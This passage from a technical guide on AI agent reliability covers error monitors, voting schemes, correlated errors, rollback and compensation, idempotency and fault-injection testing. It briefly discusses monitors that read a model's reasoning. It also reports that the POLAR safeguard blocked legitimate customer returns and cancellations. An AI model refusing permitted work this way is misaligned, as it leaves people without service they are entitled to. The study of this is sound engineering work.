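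Before buying or building such a monitor, a developer should find out whether the model's supplier provides the raw reasoning or only a summary, since a summary may omit the doubts that the monitor needs to see. The developer can then measure how much the reasoning improves detection by inserting costly errors into test runs and giving the same monitor the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both. The test should include errors that the agent would not notice, or it will overstate the monitor's performance.

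The value of reading the reasoning depends on the uplift. In the earlier example, catching a costly error saved $199,500. If one run in 10,000 contains such an error, and reading the reasoning raises the detection rate by 25 points with no extra false alarms, the reading is worth about $5 a run. If the uplift falls to 5 points with the next version of the model, the reading is worth only about $1. A developer who pays $2 a run to read the reasoning should repeat the test with every new version, and move the money to the other protections if the uplift has disappeared.

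## Repeating steps and voting on the result

The verifiers and monitors described so far have to detect an error before anything can correct it. A simpler defence is to perform each step several times and keep the most common answer. This protects well against random errors, because the correct answers outvote an occasional wrong one, and nobody has to find out which attempt went wrong or why. But if a model makes the same mistake on most attempts, the vote will select the wrong answer.

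### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) asks how to build a dependable machine from parts that each fail occasionally. He presented the work in lectures at Caltech and published it in 1956. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) outlines his scheme. The machine runs several copies of the computation in parallel and combines them after each stage, for example by majority vote, which removes most of the errors before the next stage adds new ones.

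If three copies of a step are each independently wrong 1% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. The parts that take the majority can also fail, so the scheme works only when each part's error rate is below a threshold.

The redundancy needed for voting grows slowly as a computation gets longer. For a computation of N operations and an acceptable failure probability δ, the number of parts rises by a factor proportional to log(N/δ). According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for this result, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it rigorously. With δ at 1 in 1,000, lengthening a computation from a thousand operations to a million raises the redundancy per operation by about half.

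### Voting until one answer leads

Meyerson and colleagues applied the same principle to language models in MAKER, the system that solved the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi. For each step, MAKER samples answers from the model until one answer has k more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability q, votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. With k = 3, a vote might end with five right answers and two wrong ones. That particular sequence has probability q⁵(1 − q)². In its mirror image, where every right vote becomes a wrong one and vice versa, the wrong answer wins, with probability q²(1 − q)⁵. The ratio between them is (q/(1 − q))³. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has a mirror image with this same ratio, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For any k, the odds that the right answer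 wins are therefore (q/(1 − q))^k to 1, and the probability is

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that a run of s steps contains no errors. The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time on each vote.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step is wrong | Error-free runs of a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
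| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds a third to the number of votes and reduces the share of failed runs from 64% to 1%. A developer who wants a chance t of an error-free run needs a lead of

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − q)/q)

rounded up to a whole number. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2q − 1). Since k grows with the logarithm of s, the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. At q = 0.99, a fifth vote of lead would give a 90% chance of completing a billion steps.

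The required lead depends much more on q than on the length of the run. For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the formulas give the following:

| Success rate per vote (q) | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | |

Voting also takes more computation if the model answers m steps at a time, because two answers then count as the same vote only if they agree on all m steps. The number of calls needed to collect matching votes rises with 1/q^(m − 1). At q = 0.99 and the same k, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would take about 23,000 times as much computation as voting on single steps.

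### A million steps without an error

In each call during the experiment, the model had to give one move and the resulting position of the disks. The prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models on a sample of steps. Small models made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, so they chose gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models.

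They set k to 3 and discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Long responses were a sign of confusion. The error rate rose from around 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10 when responses exceeded about 700 tokens. With k = 3 and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the voting formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

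The task suited the method in three ways. The strategy was known in advance, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were tiny, and a program could check whether two answers matched. The errors were nearly independent. When gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times.

However, that test was too small to rule out shared errors. By the rule of three, its result is consistent with both attempts failing on up to 3 steps in 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle. The full run contained a few such steps. When the researchers kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding these responses removed some of the shared errors, which improved reliability more than the small drop in the average error rate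 did.

One step still took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved another disk onto it. The right answer eventually won, but the voting rule doesn't guarantee that it would on another such step.

A refund agent should vote on the proposed payment and then send it once, to avoid repeated payments. If a program can test an answer reliably, voting is wasteful, because sampling until an answer passes takes 1/q attempts on average. At q = 0.99, that is 1.01 attempts, compared with 4.08 votes for k = 4.

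### Steps on which most votes are wrong

When q is below one half, voting lowers the chance of success, and raising k lowers it further. If a model is right on a particular step 40% of the time, the formula gives a success rate of 23% for voting with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. A run that includes one such step cannot succeed more often than that step does, even if the model is perfect on all the others.

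In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a row of cells. With n pieces of each colour, the puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. Most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps once n reached 12, and so was GPT-5.2 at n = 15. In Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step with up to 12 disks.

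The models usually chose a legal and sensible move, then wrote down the new position incorrectly. They miscounted long rows of identical letters, for example by leaving out one red piece. More votes did not help because the models tended to leave out the same piece each time.

LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, handles such a step as follows:

1. Ask the model for the next step n times. If all the answers agree, accept the answer.
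2. If they disagree, ask the model to predict eight steps ahead, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. Discard any prediction from the earlier position that contradicts the step already taken, and ask again.
4. Take the answer for the current step from each remaining prediction, and repeat until one answer leads by three votes.

Looking ahead can expose a mistake, because a position with a missing piece may lead to a contradiction a few moves later. Starting earlier also helps, because a position can be harder to handle at the start of an answer. On the hardest step of one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when its prediction began there, but every time when it began two steps earlier.

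The table compares ordinary voting with a lead of three to LEAD. Each entry gives the success rate with voting, then with LEAD.

| Pieces of each colour | Moves | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76%, 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16%, 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0%, 76% | 20%, 100% | – |
| 14 | 224 | – | 100%, 100% | 100%, 84% |
| 15 | 255 | – | 0%, 100% | 94%, 96% |
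| 16 | 288 | – | 96%, 100% | 0%, 60% |
| 17 | 323 | – | 0%, 80% | – |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with 14 or 16 pieces and almost none with 13, 15 or 17. Success seems to depend on whether a puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong, since length alone can't explain this pattern.

Comparing predictions from different starting points contributed most. Removing this comparison lowered o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from 76% to 0%, while removing lookahead lowered it to 28%.

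LEAD's opening vote has a weakness. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen at n = 16, the initial votes were so often unanimous for a wrong answer that the usual settings would have given a success rate near zero. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes to 70 in these two cases to make this less likely. The 80% and 60% in the table therefore depend on an adjustment that a developer who doesn't know the correct answers might not think to make. LEAD also used about 4.7 times as many tokens as voting for o4-mini at n = 13, and 21 times as many for GPT-5.2 at n = 17.

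The researchers did not allow tools, because they wanted to study the models' own abilities. In practice, a developer could let the model choose the move and have a program update the board, which would remove the main source of these errors.

### Errors that every attempt shares

A program can compare the exact answers to puzzles, but reports and spreadsheets contain many separate claims. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated attempts at such work agree on wrong claims. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each of 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times, and the researchers compared the attempts on 1,692 items that the benchmark's grading rules required.

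| | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All ten attempts agreed | 917 | The shared answer was wrong in 34% |
| The attempts disagreed | 775 | At least one answer was right in 74%, and the most common one in 47% |

An item that all ten attempts left out counts as agreement, so some of the 34% may be shared omissions. A language model also assigned the grades. Even so, agreement among ten attempts was weak evidence that an answer was right, and when the attempts disagreed, the majority answer was wrong more than half the time.

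VeriHarness uses the same model as a reviewer, but gives it the source files and tools to check claims against them. The model first reviews the points where the attempts differ. In a separate review, it looks for errors in the points they share, and a final stage corrects the best attempt. In the paper's example, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft, and another reports 120 million from the final document. The version history shows that 120 million is correct. All the attempts give the amount in dollars, and only a check of the source shows that it should be in euros.

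Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness raised Opus 4.8's average score from 49.6 for a single attempt to 56.1, while choosing the attempt most consistent with the others gave 50.4. Most of the benefit came on tasks where the attempts gave different answers. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, when VeriHarness only selected an attempt, it gained 6.1 points where the answers differed and 0.6 where all ten were the same.

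The review of shared claims never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right, but it accepted many errors that they shared. In about 70% of the errors it accepted, the reviewer had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. For example, it might recalculate a revenue total correctly but never check whether the growth rate based on it covers the right years. Since the reviewer used the same model as the original attempts, it tended to stop checking where they had.

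Lists of known mistakes reduced this problem. Zhang and colleagues had the model analyze its failures on practice tasks and write new checking instructions. On two benchmarks, the instructions included a warning not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts. A developer can write similar instructions from past incidents.

### Counting causes instead of copies

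The same problem affects a wide system, in which many copies of a model work at once. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it with a simple probability model of nine voters that occasionally fail for the same reason. Suppose each voter is normally wrong 5% of the time, but on 1% of inputs something misleads all of them and each is wrong 90% of the time.

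A single voter is wrong on 5.9% of inputs. If errors were independent, a majority of nine would be wrong on about 0.007%. The majority is actually wrong on 1.0%, because it almost always fails on the misleading inputs, and a thousand voters would do no better. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a common cause leaves each voter less than 50% likely to be right.

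In the migration example, nine copies that all read 03/04 as 4 March share one cause of error, so their votes are not independent. Five agents that consult the same outdated refund policy also share a cause of error, even if they use five different models. A developer can list what the copies have in common, including the model, instructions, data sources, tools and servers, and ask how a fault in each would affect the vote.

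Shared causes also change the losses of a service that doesn't use voting. Suppose a service issues a million refunds a day and makes one costly error a day on average. If the errors are independent, it will almost never make ten in one day. If they all come from a fault that occurs on one day in 1,000 and spoils 1,000 refunds, the average is the same, but the firm has to survive 1,000 costly errors in a single day.

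### Measuring shared errors

A developer can measure the overlap by having the model attempt the same steps twice, on a test set with known answers. Let e be the share of steps that each attempt gets wrong and b the share that both get wrong. If the errors were independent, b would be e². The correlation between them is

ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))

If each attempt is wrong on 50 of 1,000 steps, independence predicts two or three shared errors. If the tester finds 30, ρ is 0.58. *Odds Law* and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) both convert such a correlation into an effective number of votes:

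n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.58, nine votes are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/ρ, or 1.7.

This average can be misleading when errors are serious. In the example with nine voters and a 1% shared failure, ρ is only 0.13 and the votes are worth about 4.4 independent ones. But five independent voters with the same individual error rate would be wrong on 0.2% of inputs, a fifth of the actual rate. The tester should therefore also count how often all attempts at a step are wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine different models acting as judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. To show with 95% confidence that unanimous errors affect fewer than 1 step in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 steps without a unanimous error.

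Recording whether the wrong answers match is also useful, because wrong answers that differ split the wrong vote and so do less harm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of pairs of attempts that give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the example above, at least one attempt is wrong on 70 steps. If the wrong answers match on 28 of the 30 steps where both attempts are wrong, the result is 28/70, or 40%.

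Finally, the tester can repeat each step ten or more times and pick out those that succeed about half the time or less. Voting will not fix these steps, so they need a different prompt, a tool or another kind of check. Since failures often concentrate on a few inputs, the list of these steps may be short enough for a person to examine.

This test is worth running even when repeated runs agree at a high rate. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which had language models vote on behalf of people, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made fewer errors that vary between attempts, but at least as many that repeat every time. Better models may therefore gain less from voting, because a larger share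 of their remaining errors will repeat every time.

### What different models and different checks add

Varying the instructions is the easiest way to make copies differ. *Model Capability Dominates* tried this on competition mathematics by giving each voter a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Varying the strategies did not solve the problem, and the underlying model's ability mattered far more.

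Using different models helps more, though usually less than it would if their errors were independent. Engineers found this limit decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computer takes the majority result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how the teams' programs tended to fail together, partly because programmers with similar training misread a specification in similar ways. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the test with programs by twelve language models. Groups of three or five programs by different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% for groups written by one model.

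The gain can be smaller still. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a vote among three different models improved accuracy by 1 percentage point instead of the expected 9. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving the weaker models an equal vote probably lowered the score too.

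Choosing the most accurate models doesn't ensure that they make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, and the best panels mixed them with openly available models. Pushkin and Abbé, however, found that different models had trouble with largely different steps in Checkers Jumping. One possible explanation is that models lose count in different places but tend to choose the same wrong legal answer. A developer therefore has to measure how much the models' errors overlap on the actual task.

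Adding a different kind of check can reduce the failure rate more than adding another voter. In the nine-voter example, if a program compares each result with an independent record and catches 90% of the shared errors, the failure rate falls from 1.0% to about 0.1%, which no number of extra votes could achieve.

The votes can help decide where to apply such checks. If the system records the losing answers and the number of votes each step took, it can pause an irreversible action after a close vote until a program or a person has reviewed it. Unanimous votes also need random audits, because agreement doesn't reveal errors that every copy shares.

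## Undoing errors and resuming the work

Every check lets some errors through, and others are discovered only after the agent has acted, so the system also needs a way to recover. The earlier formula for the value of a monitor assumed that recovery always works. If a monitor catches 70% of costly errors in time but recovery succeeds in only 80% of those cases, together they prevent 56% of the losses.

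### What the system has to restore

An error can affect the agent's context, the files and running programs it controls, and the outside world, for example through payments, bookings or messages. The context is the text of instructions, actions and tool results from which the agent chooses its next step. A program can restore it exactly by deleting everything from the error onward, and can restore files from a saved copy. Undoing outside effects usually requires another company's cooperation, and some effects are permanent.

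Suppose the refund agent pays $240 into the wrong account. If the system restores only the agent's context, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. If it restores only the files, they show no payment, but the agent continues as if it had made one. Restoring both makes the context and files consistent, but the $240 is still in the wrong account.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of restoring only part of the state. Their system saves the context and the agent's working folder before each model decision. A stuck agent can return to an earlier point of its choice with a short note about the failed attempt. They tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks.

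| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restores context and files, keeps a note | 87.8% |
| Restores context but not files | 43.9% |
| Restores files but not context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent kept working in a folder that no longer matched its record of events.

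### Which actions a system can undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action exactly undoes it | Creating a file | Usually small |
| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
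| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data | The full loss |

Engineers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Some idempotent actions change the world, so "read-only" is a clearer name for the class of actions that don't. An action can also change class over time, as when a free cancellation period ends.

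Developers can make an agent's actions easier to undo by changing its tools. If the delete command moves records to a hidden folder for 30 days, for example, deletion is reversible during that time. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model or planner can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it.

### Preparing the remedy in advance

Databases have long offered transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Transactions are impractical for a task that lasts hours and involves several companies, because an agent can't, for example, lock an airline's seats while it looks for a hotel. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a long transaction split into small ones, each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. If a step fails, the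 system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

Ordinary code should carry out compensating actions where possible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the inputs for these actions, because the model may invent them. A program can avoid this risk by, for example, storing the booking number when it makes a booking and using that number for any cancellation.

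### A booking that fails at step seven

The following invented task has ten steps. An agent arranges a business trip and prepares a remedy for each action before taking it.

| Step | Action | Class | Prepared remedy | Cost of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the trip request | Read-only | None needed | $0 |
| 2 | Search for flights and hotels | Read-only | None needed | $0 |
| 3 | Save a draft itinerary | Reversible | Delete the draft | $0 |
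| 4 | Place a free hold on a flight | Reversible | Release the hold | $0 |
| 5 | Book a hotel | Compensable | Cancel the booking | $40 |
| 6 | Email the itinerary to the client | Compensable | Send a correction | Some confusion |
| 7 | Pay $600 for the flight | Compensable | Cancel the ticket | $150 |
| 8 | Buy a $90 non-refundable train ticket | Irreversible | None | $90 |
| 9 | Add the trip to the traveller's calendar | Reversible | Delete the entry | $0 |
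| 10 | Send the tickets to the traveller | Compensable | Send a correction | Some confusion |

If the bank declines the payment at step 7 and the company has no other card, the system sends the client a correction, cancels the hotel, releases the flight and deletes the draft. The company loses $40. It would have lost $130 if the agent had bought the train ticket before paying for the flight. Irreversible steps should therefore come as late as possible, after the steps most likely to fail.

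The right response is different if the agent sends the payment and no reply arrives. Paying again could cost another $600, but assuming the payment went through could leave the traveller without a ticket. Cancelling the hotel could leave the traveller with a paid flight and nowhere to stay. The agent should check whether the payment service has a payment with the reference number it sent. If it does, the agent continues at step 8. If it doesn't, the agent repeats step 7 with the same reference. If the check is inconclusive, the agent should pause and alert a person.

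The failure could also reveal an earlier mistake. Suppose the payment page shows a flight on 4 March, and a check finds that the client meant 3 April. The agent misread the date at step 1, so the system has to undo steps 3 to 6 and remove the misread date from the context.

Zhai and colleagues propose a simpler rule for choosing where to resume. The system finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and returns to the point just before it. In this example, that action is the hotel booking, so the system would keep steps 1 to 4, including the misread date and the hold on the wrong flight. The rule works when users change their minds, because the earlier steps were right when the agent took them. But after an error, the system has to return to a point before the first wrong step.

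In tests with simulated tools and changed instructions, the rule gave results about as good as undoing everything and starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). It discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions instead of 11.41, but used 17% more tokens.

### When the reply never arrives

Programmers handle lost replies by attaching a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request, like the payment reference above. The receiving service can then recognise a repeated request and ignore it, but only if it checks the key.

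*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 business workflows. It ran each task once normally and once with a fault in which a change took effect but the agent received no confirmation. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. Where the normal run succeeded, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of cases.

When agents simply retried, they repeated an external effect in 53.3% of runs. Adding idempotency keys to every request reduced this only to 45.4%, because just three of the twelve workflows used services that checked the keys. In those three, agents with keys always recovered and never repeated an effect. Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped (51.7%), since the log couldn't show whether the other system had made the change.

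A system can also prevent repeated actions without establishing what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and other faults into a system that carried out agents' actions, and kept a separate record of every real effect. The full system logged each action and attached a key before sending it, then checked with the receiving system after a crash. It repeated none of 200 actions, compared with 117 of 200 for each of three simpler versions.

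Without the action log and related checks, the system still repeated no actions, but all 170 completed effects in one set of tests lacked a completion record. Without the check after a crash, it could not determine the outcome in any of the 100 cases where the action had taken effect. In the booking example, such a system would never pay twice, but it could not determine whether the traveller had a ticket.

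The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected version. Xu replayed stored model responses, so the comparison excludes the time an agent spends waiting for its model, and the slowdown could be much smaller in real use. The system also refused to mark an action as complete without saved evidence, which left 75 of 100 cases unresolved when writing the evidence failed. The experiment used one program and a local test database, so its counts may not apply to real payment services.

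### Returning to an earlier point

AgentRewind's advantage was largest on medium and long tasks. Zhuang and colleagues also continued 50 repeatedly failed runs from identical copies, once with an agent that could rewind and once with an agent that could only continue forwards. The agents that could rewind completed 30% of the runs, and the others completed 8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of programming tasks, rewinding scored 83.1%, continuing 78.7% and restarting from the beginning 70.8%.

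One of their cases shows why restarting can do worse. An agent had to repair software for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the software but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from that point created new damaged files, but they differed from the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost the software repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

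These results depended on feedback from a program that identified the first unmet requirement after each submission. An agent that made a silent error would get no such signal to rewind. AgentRewind also restores only the working folder, so it can't unsend a message or reverse a payment.

Rollback-Induced Reflection, a method from Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, doesn't rely entirely on the agent to ask for help. It works as follows:

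1. A second call to the same model reviews the run when the agent asks, or after four to eight steps. The more concerned the reviewer is, the sooner the next review comes.
2. If the run has gone wrong, the system narrows the cause to a range of steps. It then picks the latest saved state in that range from which the obstacle is absent.
3. It restores that state and keeps a memory of the goal, facts about the environment, earlier attempts and the reason for the last failure.

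The memory leaves out claims about the current state. For example, after the booking system releases a flight hold, "this airline allows free holds" is still useful, but "the seat is on hold" is no longer true.

Yu and colleagues compared the method with five others, using three models on household tasks, science experiments and general research questions. It had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, and its average was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative's, depending on the model. The exception was research questions with Qwen3.8-27B, where a method based only on reflection about mistakes had a success rate of 52.6%, compared with 50.7% for Yu and colleagues' method.

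On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary agent scored 67.9%. Reflection alone raised this only to 70.5% and rollback alone only to 69.4%, but the two together raised it to 76.8%. Rollback can even do harm. GA-Rollback, another rollback method, scored only 53.5% on the same tasks while rolling back about three times as often.

### Undoing a group of actions

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS limits how much it may have to undo by grouping its actions into bounded transactions, and it saves the state before each one. It decides whether to keep the changes based on a measure of the fault's severity. If it rejects them, an "undo agent" reverses the recorded actions.

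This suits repairs whose success is easy to measure. It protects less against damage the measure leaves out, such as a repair that restores a website but deletes its logs. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, found that the evidence for such practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study from production.

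### Finding the way back before acting

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. A person first lists how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers that run from an exact inverse to a permanent outside effect. For each proposed group of actions, a program assembles the steps that would undo it. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and blocks the group if the lowest score is below 0.80. In the booking example, a hotel with a small cancellation fee might score 0.85 and pass, but the train ticket would score 0.

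In tests with six models acting as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 pairings of model and company. It raised the airline scores of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks. In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request.

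The tests also give no evidence that finding an undo path works better than blocking nearly every change. A version that took roughly the blocking approach gained 0.087 on airline tasks with one model, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Reversibility doesn't show whether an action is right, so a developer could use a low score to trigger an extra check instead of a refusal.

Recovery is still uncommon in research on agents that keep information between tasks. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, the fewest for any of the ten capabilities they counted. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct their own memory or undo a partly completed workflow, and even fewer works covered reversing effects in the outside world. The 435 works don't cover the whole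 field, but a buyer should not assume that an agent product with "rollback" can reverse anything beyond its own files.

### When a retry repeats the error

A restored agent has the same model and nearly the same context, so it may repeat a systematic error. Suppose that 70 of 100 failed runs contain a systematic error that recurs on every retry, and the other 30 contain a random slip that a retry corrects 90% of the time. The first retry fixes 27 runs and the second fixes about three more. Further retries fix almost none, because nearly all the remaining runs contain the systematic error.

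A system should therefore limit retries and change something before each one, such as the instructions, the tool or the model. The easiest change is to add a note about the failed attempt. Without such a note, AgentRewind did worse than not rewinding at all. But a note can also mislead the agent. For example, if the agent writes after one declined card that the airline rejects all cards, it may rule out a payment that would have worked.

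The system also needs a record of outside effects that a rollback doesn't erase. If it returns to a point before the client email, the restored context won't include the email, and the agent may send it again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions a system called ACRFence that keeps such a record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict later retries. The paper also warns that restoring a local copy doesn't prove that a disclosure has been undone. For example, deleting an email draft doesn't remove the copy in the client's inbox.

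### When nothing can be undone

Some irreversible actions have an alternative that commits the agent to less. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a "safe default" as the available action that serves the same intention with the least outside commitment. An agent could draft a message instead of sending it, or hold a seat instead of buying it. If no such alternative is good enough, a developer has five main safeguards.

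**Delay.** Holding an irreversible payment before releasing it leaves time to cancel it, but this helps only if somebody discovers the error before the hold ends. If discovery times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 hours, a one-hour hold stops 8% of wrong payments and a 24-hour hold stops 86%. Holds also slow the service, and an offer may expire in the meantime.

**Trial execution.** Before deleting records, an agent can run the deletion on a copy or count the records the command would delete. If it expects 12 records and the count is 200,000, it should stop. Somebody has to maintain a realistic copy, and a trial can miss conditions that exist only in the live system. Many outside services offer no trial mode.

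**Limits on the amount at stake.** A $500 cap on each payment still lets an agent spend $50,000 in a hundred payments, so the day's total should be capped too. An agent that moves data can work in batches. Moving 200,000 customer records in batches of 1,000, with a 30-second check after each, adds 100 minutes and exposes 0.5% of the records before the first check. An error that affects only rare records may still pass several checks. Limits also block some legitimate work, which people then have to handle.

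**Human approval.** If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and a $3 human review catches 80% of the wrong ones, the review is worthwhile for payments above $3,750, by the same reasoning as for an automatic check. The reviewer should see the exact recipient, the amount and the evidence, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. Too many approval requests will tire reviewers, as too many alarms do.

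**Notice to those affected.** A company can't take back a leaked password, but the user can change it once told. Notice is easy to send, though it can bring complaints, legal claims and needless alarm if the report is wrong. It quickly becomes less useful, and in the recorded incidents some affected organisations waited weeks or months. Preparing contact details and a draft message in advance shortens the delay.

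### Testing recovery before relying on it

Engineers can also test recovery by deliberately inserting errors, a method called fault injection. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, it suits faults that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. It should be done in a test environment with imitation payment and message services.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which one fault occurs at the first suitable tool call from halfway through the task onwards. Later calls work normally, so recovery is always possible. Before the experiment, a self-test confirms that each fault occurs exactly once and at the right time. Even so, two kinds of fault occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, because in the other trials the agent never called the affected tool. The study excluded those trials, which would have inflated the agents' recovery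 rate if counted as successes.

For the booking agent, a tester could inject the following faults:

| Fault | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| The program crashes just before sending the payment | One payment, then step 8 |
| The payment succeeds but no reply arrives | One payment, then step 8 |
| The bank declines the payment | No hotel booking, flight hold or draft remains, and the client has a correction |
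| The hotel's cancellation service fails during the undo | The system retries, then alerts a person |
| The trip request contains a date that the agent misreads | A check finds the error before the agent books the hotel |

The fourth fault is easy to overlook, but compensating actions can fail too, so they need their own keys and retry limits. The fifth is a silent error, and tests that include only crashes would not check whether the system can detect it.

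The tester should record how long it takes to detect each fault and how long it then takes to restore a sound state. The two times together must fit within the period in which the remedy works, so the slowest cases matter more than the average. Suppose the hotel allows cancellation for 24 hours, detection usually takes two hours and recovery takes one. If detection takes more than 23 hours in one case in ten, the company will be unable to cancel in those cases, even though the usual total is only three hours.

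Afterwards, the tester should compare the result with a fault-free run of the same task, checking files, running programs, scheduled jobs, accounts and passwords, and looking for repeated, missing or unexplained effects in outside systems. Evidence of those effects should come from the outside systems' own records, as in Xu's experiment, because the agent's log may contain the same errors the agent made.

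If 200 independent recoveries produce no double payments, the rate of double payments could still be up to 1.5%, by the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 recoveries without a double payment. A program can inject faults and check the results, so a developer can run tests on this scale and repeat them whenever the model, the tools or an outside service changes.
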